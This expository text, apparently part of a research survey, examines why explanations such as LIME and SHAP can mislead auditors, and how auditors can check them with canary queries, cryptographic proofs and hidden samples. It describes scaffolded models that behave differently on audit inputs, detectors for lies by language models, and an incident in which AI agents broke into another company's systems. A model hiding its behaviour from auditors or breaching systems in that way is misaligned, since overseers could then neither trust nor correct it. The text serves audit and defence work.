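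$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x_0) = E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation restricts the set of models that give the same prediction to those that would also get the same explanation. It is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model, and informative if the remaining set is also less complex than the original.

Decision trees show why ruling out a model or two isn't enough. A gradient explanation measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out any tree with a threshold exactly at the applicant's income, but not a nearly identical tree with the threshold a cent higher.

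Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels, which is called its Rademacher complexity. Draw *n* inputs from the data and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, where agreement is the average of label times output. The Rademacher complexity of a set *G* is the average of this best agreement over many draws and tosses:

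$$R_n(G) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\Bigl[\sup_{g \in G} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the random label of input $x_i$. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the maximum is 1, and a value of 1 means that the set contains a perfect fit for every labelling.

An invented loan model uses only income and gives an applicant with an average income a score of 0. Two other applicants have incomes one unit above and one unit below the average. If the model must be a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, it can fit opposite labels perfectly, for an agreement of 1. When both labels are the same, disagreement on one applicant cancels agreement on the other, so the best agreement is 0. The average over all four labellings is 0.5. Once an explanation gives the slope, only one line remains, and its average agreement with random labels is 0. If the model can be any smooth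 curve, some curve fits each labelling even when the slope at the average income is known.

| Models the person considers possible | Complexity after the prediction | Complexity after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.5 | 0 |
| All smooth curves with outputs from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Smooth functions and deep trees

Gradient explanations are never informative about the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, as the second row of the table illustrates. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take any function that fits the random labels and replace it with *f* in a tiny region around $x_0$, joining the two smoothly. The new function has the same gradient as *f* at $x_0$ and still fits the random labels, because the region is small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs. The proof assumes that the features are continuous, so that a sampled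 input almost never coincides with $x_0$.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, again with continuous features, even though it uses the model's outputs across the whole population. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on rows that share at least one exact value with that person. A deep tree can put each sampled input in its own leaf, small enough to contain none of these rows. It can then give these leaves any labels and set its other leaves to produce the required SHAP values.

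The result also holds for sums of deep trees in which each tree uses a single column. For these models, the SHAP value of a column is exactly that column's contribution minus its average contribution. The attributions are therefore correct, but a reader still can't use them to infer the model's output for someone with a slightly different income.

"Uninformative" therefore doesn't mean "false", because the theorems concern only what follows for other inputs.

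One of the examples is closely related to scaffolding. Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same value, and the model is a step function on a known grid whose outputs average zero. SHAP's mixed rows include some where the two columns differ. No real person has such a row, so the provider can choose the model's outputs there to produce the desired attributions without changing any real decision. SHAP is therefore uninformative here, even if the grid is coarse. If every combination of values could occur in the data, SHAP would be informative about step functions on the same grid, given a large enough sample.

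### How far the gradient result reaches LIME

Günther and colleagues describe LIME as an approximation to the gradient but prove no theorem about it. The approximation is good in some cases. For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with enough samples, a variant called C-LIME gives the same result as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. But unlike LIME, C-LIME weights all its samples equally, has no penalty and does not divide columns into bins.

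LIME for images is less like a gradient, because it switches whole regions on and off. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that for smooth models, LIME's scores resemble integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from the replacement image to the original. Günther and colleagues expect their results to hold for gradients averaged over small neighbourhoods, but think integrated gradients may behave differently.

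However, their proof can be adapted to an actual LIME run, because the explanation depends on the model's outputs for a finite list of perturbed inputs. A differentiable function can match those outputs and still fit any labels on other inputs, so the explanation is uninformative about the class of all such functions. Even testing every masked version of a photograph would not determine how the model responds to any other photograph. The adapted proof also assumes continuous inputs, such as pixel values, and would need some changes for text.

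### What makes explanations informative again

The first remedy is to know that the model is simple. A tree with at most *K* levels has at most $2^K$ leaves. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output, so the values and the prediction together determine that average. If fitting the random labels uses all the leaves, the tree has none left to correct its average. Some labellings that were possible before the explanation then become impossible, so SHAP is informative about trees of limited depth if the sample is large enough.

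For gradients, there must be a limit β on how quickly the slope changes with distance, as well as a limit on the slope itself. Otherwise, the slope could change immediately next to $x_0$. With this limit, a straight-line prediction at distance *r* is wrong by at most β*r*²/2. Suppose the slope in the direction of interest is 0.5 and β is 1. At a distance of 0.2, the predicted rise is 0.1 and the true rise is between 0.08 and 0.12. At a distance of 1, the predicted rise is 0.5, but the true rise could be anything from 0 to 1. The explanation counts as informative in both cases, because any reduction in complexity satisfies the definition. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet measure how much information an explanation provides.

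The other remedy is to guarantee that the explanation holds across a neighbourhood. For a gradient explanation, this means limiting how much the gradient can change within a stated distance of $x_0$. The explanation is then informative about all functions with a bounded slope, however sharply they bend elsewhere.

Any guarantee about a model has to come from the model's behaviour, because some explainers give stable scores for almost any model. Agarwal and colleagues proved that if a model's slope never exceeds α and the noise added to its inputs has standard deviation σ, C-LIME's expected scores change by at most α/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs. Observing scores within this limit therefore doesn't rule out any model whose slope is at most α.

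Two papers give methods for finding a neighbourhood in which a surrogate explanation is reliable. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) describes a search for a box around the input in which the surrogate is guaranteed to match the model, and reports that misleading explanations had much poorer boxes. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that uses only queries to find the largest cube in which an explanation meets a chosen standard with high probability. If a provider answers these queries by a different rule from the one it applies to customers, the certificate covers only the rule used for the queries.

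A provider could also claim that its model is simple, and an auditor can sometimes disprove this. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which one gender gets a positive outcome above an income of 50,000 and the other below it. No linear model can follow that rule, so explanations that reveal it contradict a provider's claim that its model is linear. Explanations consistent with a linear model don't prove the claim, though.

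Simplicity also doesn't guarantee that the scores mean what readers expect. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers have found flaws in SHAP scores even for differentiable models and for models whose outputs can change only at a limited rate.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that we can't reliably use SHAP values to answer questions about flexible models such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score.

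If income is a model's only feature, its SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score over the reference data. Suppose two models both give the applicant 0.6 and average 0.4, so the SHAP value is 0.2 for both. Near the applicant's income, one model's score could rise with income while the other's falls, as long as their scores elsewhere bring both averages to 0.4. A positive attribution for income therefore doesn't mean that earning more would raise the applicant's score.

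The theorem extends this to any number of features and any test that uses only the attributions. If a test returns "rising" with at least 90% probability for every model whose score rises, it also returns "rising" with about 90% probability or more for some models whose score falls, so in the worst case it is no better than a random guess that ignores the attributions.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference data, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify, but LIME doesn't. The theorem also requires the feature to be continuous, or at least to take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly apply to ContextCite, which either keeps or removes each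 sentence. Some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, and the class of models must be able to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

The proof requires a rich class of possible models, but the models themselves can consist of a few linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) misses this part of the argument when it calls the result unsurprising because a linear summary obviously can't describe a highly non-linear model.

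Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case, using models of the form $ax^n - x$ with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at *x* = 1 the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models if the average of $x^n$ over the reference data is between 0.5 and 1. This result seems to need another condition, such as reference values that average zero. With *n* = 2, the sign is wrong for 29% to 31% of the models under that added condition, but for only about 2% if every reference value is 0.8. SHAP's reliability therefore depends heavily on the reference data, even for simple models.

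Their experiments used ten trained networks for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted which way the output would change, or whether it would be unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing.

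The image result is weak evidence about LIME in ordinary use, because the test treated individual pixels as features instead of regions. It also fitted LIME to only 100 noisy copies, although even the smallest images had 784 pixels. The SHAP result on tabular data is more relevant, but it mainly shows that comparing an input with the whole population is a poor guide to the effect of a small change.

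Querying the model directly works better than using a surrogate. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries are enough to check ten features for sensitivity, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### The cost of checking someone else's explanations

An auditor may not be able to choose any queries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who receives only a random sample of cases with the provider's decisions and explanations. Each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations exceed a chosen error rate within their own regions.

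To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall in its region. If the region covers one applicant in 10,000, finding 100 such cases takes about a million applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that even if the auditor pools weak evidence from many regions, the number of cases required in the worst case grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With fewer cases, any method the auditor uses will, for some model and explainer, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

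This lower bound assumes that the auditor wants a precise estimate, that λ is very small, and that at least one feature is continuous. The proof also includes a factor of 1/2,592, so the guaranteed minimum can be far below 1/λ. The rate of growth therefore matters more than the exact number. A matching upper bound shows that an auditor can succeed when the regions are reasonably large.

High-dimensional data can make the regions extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that coverage is less than one case in a billion.

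The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, which specifies no region, and fits LIME only loosely, since LIME doesn't normally report one. It also doesn't apply to auditors who can send their own inputs. An auditor who can generate realistic cases inside the region can estimate one explanation's error rate to within five percentage points with about 400 queries, however small the region is. KNN-CAD and the other defences against scaffolding rely on this stronger kind of access. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead in other ways.

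### Do the worst cases matter in practice?

Defenders of these explanations can reply that nobody trains a tree to hide arbitrary labels in tiny leaves. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) similarly notes that Rademacher complexity ignores the tendency of good learning algorithms to choose functions with small errors. Restricting *F* to accurate models would account for this tendency, but it wouldn't be enough for deep trees, because tiny leaves have almost no effect on accuracy. Defenders would need evidence that training avoids trees with arbitrary labels in tiny leaves, which is a stronger claim than that training produces accurate models.

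Günther and colleagues' result on anchors shows that the definition of "informative" is also very strict. An anchor is a rule such as "applicants who earn over 40,000 and have no missed payments are accepted", together with the percentage of matching people for whom it is right. An anchor that is right for 99% of them is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, while one that is right for 100% is informative. Yet an applicant would still find the 99% rule useful, since it would be correct for all of ten randomly chosen matching applicants about 90% of the time. It counts as uninformative because, after the sample has been drawn, there is always a tree whose exceptions fall on exactly those ten people.

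Günther and colleagues anticipate the related objection that a local explanation is only meant to account for one decision. They answer that explainers examine the model's behaviour on other inputs anyway, so the explanation should reveal something about that behaviour. This standard is reasonable for a claim about how the model treats people in general, but less so for a claim about a single deletion, which the auditor can check directly.

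Collecting more explanations doesn't necessarily help either. Günther and colleagues say their negative results extend to any finite number of uninformative explanations. This is compatible with the theorem in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, which uses an average over an entire distribution of inputs.

Experiments have given mixed results. LIME recovered most of the words used by small, sparse text classifiers, and ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of new random deletions fairly well. SHAP did badly on trained networks when Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on small changes to a feature. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanations added after training can succeed, but that standard training doesn't guarantee the conditions they need.

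A more decisive experiment would repeat Günther and colleagues' comparison with models that people train in practice. Researchers could train several hundred models on the same data, with different architectures and random seeds, and choose a real input. They would group the models that give nearly the same prediction for it, then find those in the group that also have nearly the same explanation. If explanations are informative in practice, models that match on both should agree more often on new real inputs than models that match only on the prediction. They should measure this agreement at several distances from the original input, since an explanation may be useful only near that input.

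They should also include scaffolded models. The result for ordinary models matters most to a developer debugging their own model, and a clear rise in agreement would be a good answer to the worst-case theorems. An auditor can't assume that an untrusted provider's model is typical of what training produces, because the provider chooses the model and may have built it to produce the same explanations as a harmless one.

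## What can an audit conclude from these explanations?

The conclusions an audit can draw depend largely on who controls the model's answers and whether they have something to hide. The same LIME result can give a developer a good lead but be almost useless in a dispute with a lender accused of discrimination.

### Three settings

A developer debugging their own model can use an explanation without trusting it. If LIME ranks an identification code as the most important part of a scanned page, the developer can cover the code on a few hundred pages and see whether the predictions change. A wrong lead wastes only some time. The main risks are accidental, such as missingness bias or a partition that hides a shortcut.

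In a cooperative outside audit, the provider supplies the original data, the code and repeated access to the model. The auditor can then show how much replacing certain units with a stated value changed the outputs on the inputs tested. A claim about what drives real decisions also needs tests on natural inputs. Even with full cooperation, the auditor can't identify causes that are missing from the data. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that receives patients' ages but not their smoking habits. An explainer might point to age even when smoking caused the disease.

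The third setting is an audit of a provider with a reason to conceal, such as a bank whose customer may use the explanation to challenge a refusal in court. The bank either computes the explanation itself or supplies every response the auditor uses to compute it. Explanations are better at raising suspicion here than at removing it. A high attribution for race gives the auditor something to check on real cases, but a model built to hide its use of race would also produce an attribution of zero.

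### The case against relying on the provider

Bordt and colleagues argue that in adversarial settings, explanations of individual decisions are "either trivial or harmful". People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and all three require the explanation to be true. But because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, a provider can choose among many defensible explanations without tampering with any of them.

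The provider's main choices are the explainer, its settings, the model and the reference data that supply replacement values. In one test, four explainers gave markedly different attributions for the same person and income-prediction model. In another, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their diabetes predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. In an invented example with two population groups, switching the reference data from one group to both moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

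These illustrations use small datasets and mostly show individual cases. They establish that a provider can choose among explanations, but not how often it could find one that hides a particular fault.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that the provider's explanations become redundant once someone can check them. Even a basic check requires sending inputs to the model, and an examiner who can do that can measure directly whether the model accepts fewer women than men.

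The best reply to this argument is that it applies much less to explainers the auditor runs than to explanations the provider supplies. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and mainly require that the examiner design them. An auditor who chooses the partition, the replacement values and the kernel removes three of the provider's four choices. Explainers can also help auditors decide what to test. Someone has to suspect gender bias before testing for it directly, whereas an explainer can screen hundreds of units and reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, such as the identification codes.

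The lack of a single true reason also matters less once the auditor has chosen a specific question, such as how deleting one sentence would affect this answer. The remaining choice is the model itself, which is harder to deal with because the provider may have built it to mislead.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) raise a broader objection in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A model may accept two otherwise identical applicants from different groups but penalise one more heavily for debt and reward the other more generously for income. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explainer applied after training can certify that a model is free of this kind of bias, because doing so requires assumptions about causes that observed data can't verify. An auditor can partly address this by querying the model with applications that differ only in group, but these queries can't show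 how group membership affected the applicant's income or debt.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

A provider that runs an explainer honestly can still run it many times and report the result it likes best. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* tests how easily an auditor can catch this with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In its hypothetical example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't mention that being male would also have been enough.

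In the study, an explanation counts as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. The researchers simulated a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status, and gave the auditor the provider's code, random seeds and stated criterion. When the stated criterion was the smallest overall change, the auditor detected the cherry-picking within ten cases. When it was the fewest features changed, many explanations tied, so the auditor found no evidence of cherry-picking in ten cases and found it in only eight of 100.

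Detection is much harder if the auditor doesn't know the seeds. The researchers compared explanations that could change any feature with restricted ones that could not change sensitive features, using 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average, so the selective provider scored better on the usual measure of quality. Detection was infeasible in almost all realistic cases when the auditor had only the finished explanations.

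Even if a provider discloses everything, it can look at the results before choosing a criterion that favours the result it wants. Rerunning the code would confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but not that the provider tried nothing else. The study therefore recommends agreeing on seeds before anyone sees the results, combining several seeds, and stating computing budgets as a number of model evaluations instead of minutes.

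The experiments didn't include LIME or SHAP, but the same recommendations make sense for them. LIME's results also vary with the seed, and a provider could search through partitions and kernel widths. Averaging over seeds makes LIME's scores more stable but doesn't protect against a partition chosen to hide something.

### Proving that the explainer ran correctly

Cryptography can limit the provider's freedom. In response to Bordt and colleagues, *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a bank prove it ran LIME correctly while keeping its model secret.

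The bank publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later substitute other weights that match it. LIME's settings can be public or committed in the same way. For each application, the bank then returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the recipient verify that the bank computed the explanation from the committed model by the agreed procedure, without seeing the weights or any private settings.

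The proof covers LIME's main steps. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, which together determine the perturbed inputs, so the bank can't keep trying seeds until it likes the result. The proof then confirms the model's output on each perturbed input, any distance weights, and the fitted surrogate. To check the surrogate without repeating the lasso fit, it uses the lasso's dual, a companion problem whose value can never exceed the lowest value the lasso's objective can reach. If the surrogate's objective value is close to a value of the dual, the surrogate must be close to the best possible fit.

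Yadav and colleagues tested this on neural networks with two layers of 16 units and on small random forests. With 300 perturbed inputs, proofs for the neural networks took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate and about 0.12 seconds to check. Those times would be practical for loan decisions, but the experiments don't show that the method could handle a large language model.

The proof also can't show that the model treats perturbed and real inputs alike. A commitment ties the bank to one function, but that function can contain two rules. The scaffolded model from the first section, for example, uses part *a* for complete prompts and part *c* for incomplete ones. LIME attributes the output entirely to *c* even when it is run correctly, and the bank could honestly prove that it ran LIME that way.

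Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a provider from training a model to produce innocuous explanations, and they suggest adding a proof of how the provider trained the model. Someone would still have to examine the training procedure to check that it didn't reward concealment.

However, ExpProof can prevent the bank from keeping a separate model for auditors if ordinary customers' decisions also come with proofs tied to the same commitment. The committed model receives only the application, so its decision can't depend on who sent it. Comparing perturbed and real inputs wouldn't reveal a separate model.

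### Hidden verification queries

Without such proofs, an auditor can check some of the answers against a second source. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case that shows why this matters. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators then found fewer scams, even though Meta had not screened its advertisements systematically.

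The auditor's check uses verification queries, also called canaries. These are inputs for which the auditor already knows the model's normal answer, for example from having sent them earlier through the public service. The auditor mixes them into the audit, and a changed answer to any of them exposes the provider. If the audit contains *n* queries, the provider alters *m* of the answers, and there are *k* canaries, the chance of detection is

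$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where *q* is the probability that the provider can't tell a canary from any other query.

Suppose an audit has 400 queries, the provider alters 40 answers, and *q* is 0.8. Each canary then has an 8% chance of exposing the provider, and 20 canaries have a combined chance of 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%.

But a provider may need to alter far fewer than 40 answers. Godinot and colleagues point out that in an audit of 400 people divided equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a difference of one percentage point in the groups' acceptance rates. Twenty canaries would detect those changes only about 8% of the time. A 90% chance of detecting them would require about 575 canaries, more than there are queries in the audit.

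Canaries can also protect an explainer's queries, but they should preferably be perturbed inputs, because an ordinary case would stand out among hundreds of perturbed ones. The auditor could get the canaries' normal answers beforehand through a customer account. This would catch a provider that overrides answers for auditors, but not a scaffolded model, which gives the same misleading answer to a perturbed input no matter who sends it.

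### Hiding the audit in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues' main proposal, R²esPIR, hides the entire audit sample from the provider. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then draws a random sample of cases and retrieves only the answers for those cases, using a technique called private information retrieval.

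In this technique, the auditor sends an encrypted request that marks the position of the answer it wants in the provider's table. The provider combines the request with the whole table, and the auditor decrypts the result to get that answer. The provider never learns which position the auditor marked, and the commitment prevents the provider from changing the table. A retrieval from an 8-gigabyte table took about 3.6 seconds.

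The provider can therefore no longer correct only the cases that count. To pass reliably, it has to alter answers throughout the candidate set, with some margin in case the sample happens to be unfavourable. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a provider that wants to hide half the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. The table shows three of their seven settings, with 50 canaries and *q* equal to 0.8.

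| Data and protected attribute | Answers altered, known sample | Answers altered, hidden sample | Detection, known sample | Detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These figures probably overstate the advantage of hiding the sample. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, but fewer might also be enough. In all seven settings, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the permitted difference between groups, so Godinot and colleagues assumed that the provider would erase the difference entirely. A provider willing to take some risk could change fewer answers. By a rough calculation for COMPAS and race, altering about 94 answers would let it pass 80% of the time, and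 the canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, only slightly above the 67.9% for a known sample.

The more solid guarantee is that the provider can't tailor its answers to the sample or change them once the auditor starts asking. It can still falsify answers across the whole candidate set, and a good result provides little information about people the set doesn't represent.

The protocol measures fairness, but an auditor could adapt it to explanations by filling the candidate set with perturbed versions of many people's records. This would hide whose decision the auditor was examining, but the provider would still know that the inputs were perturbed, so a scaffolded model could apply its harmless rule to all of them.

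### What better access buys

An auditor could also ask for more access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this helps compared with more queries or more computing power. In their manipulation test, a provider receives one input but reports the model's response to a different one. The provider picks a substitute input that gets the opposite decision with similar confidence, so the false answer looks plausible.

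The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, then trained detectors to tell honest responses from substituted ones on classifiers not used in the detectors' training. They scored the detectors by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Auditor's access | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Decision only | stays at about 0.50 |
| Adding the raw score behind the decision | +0.08 |
| Adding the last hidden layer | +0.06 |
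| Adding the middle hidden layer | almost none |
| Adding the first hidden layer | +0.05 |

When the detectors saw only the model's decisions, neither more queries nor a larger detector helped. When they had some access to the model's internals, more queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but more computing power rarely did. The first hidden layer was useful probably because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard. By contrast, queries and computing power mattered most for estimating the difference between two groups' average predictions, and access to internals added little.

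The result for decisions alone shouldn't discourage auditors who can see only a model's decisions. Each detector in that study had to judge a single response from an unfamiliar model. The anomaly-based defence against scaffolding also uses only final decisions, but it compares many of them with decisions about similar real people, and it caught every concealing model in its tests. The two studies also examined different kinds of deception, so better access to internals may not help as much against scaffolding.

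Goyal, Cen and Ho trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types. More data sometimes lowered their scores on new types. A detector that an auditor trains on known forms of concealment may therefore fail on a form that the provider invents.

### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

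If a provider refuses access, an auditor can study an open model instead, but should be cautious about assuming that the closed one works similarly. In deletion tests by Chlenski and colleagues, the median agreement between two models' attributions fell from 0.451 with sentences to 0.168 with single words. The models' answers agreed more, at about 0.72, but much of this came from both models answering correctly. Agreement between answers dropped to 0.498 among questions whose correct answer was "true".

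Stand-ins work better for some prompts than for others. In one test, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, predicted which sentence in a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single part most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing a sentence by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's overall confidence in an answer didn't indicate when it would be a good stand-in.

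Similar internals are also an unreliable guide to how another model will respond to deletions. The open models' attention fell on much the same parts of a prompt (median agreement was about 0.9), but one model's attention was almost useless for predicting how deletions would affect another.

A stand-in can therefore suggest which sentences to test on the closed model, but it can't rule out concealment, because an open model wouldn't contain a hidden rule that a provider had added to its own model.

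### Legal rights and evaluator access

The legal right to an explanation doesn't necessarily include the access needed to check it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require LIME, SHAP or any other particular method, and it's unclear whether an attribution chart would be enough.

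Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but relies on their classification of systems as high-risk, so a postponement could limit its effect without changing its own date. Anyone relying on the article will need to check which dates are in force for the type of system concerned.

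Outsiders' access to the largest AI companies depends mostly on agreements. Goyal, Cen and Ho describe an investigation in August 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

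Another option is embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. In October, Reuters reported on a dispute over what independent reviews of AI companies make public. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum between a few embedded evaluators, who have significant access, and many outside auditors, who are more independent but have less access.

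Evaluators inside a company may be able to run tests that outsiders can't, if the scope they agreed with the company allows it. For example, they could suppress a model's internal representation of missing text and check whether its answers change. But these evaluators depend on the company for access, so outside auditors with customer accounts remain useful as an independent check on how the model treats ordinary users.

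### A short audit protocol

An auditor who wants to use a surrogate-based explanation as evidence could proceed as follows.

1. Before seeing any attributions, write down the question, the partition, the replacement value, the explainer's settings and the random seeds. If the provider runs the explainer, both sides should contribute to the seeds.
2. Repeat the analysis with several seeds, a coarser partition and a partition with different boundaries. Report every run, including those that disagree.
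3. Report how well the surrogate predicts responses to perturbed inputs that played no part in the fitting, and how far its prediction for the real input is from the model's output.
4. Compare the model's answers to perturbed inputs with its answers to natural inputs that contain the same information. Send some of both through ordinary customer accounts, in case the model or the provider recognises the auditor.
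5. Confirm each important finding by another method. For a loan model, this could mean changing one column in real applications and checking that the rest of each application still makes sense. With enough access, it could also mean a test inside the model.
6. Limit the conclusion to what the tests covered. For example: "Deleting the sentence about the missed payment lowered the probability of refusal from 0.8 to 0.3, and a naturally written application without that fact scored 0.35."
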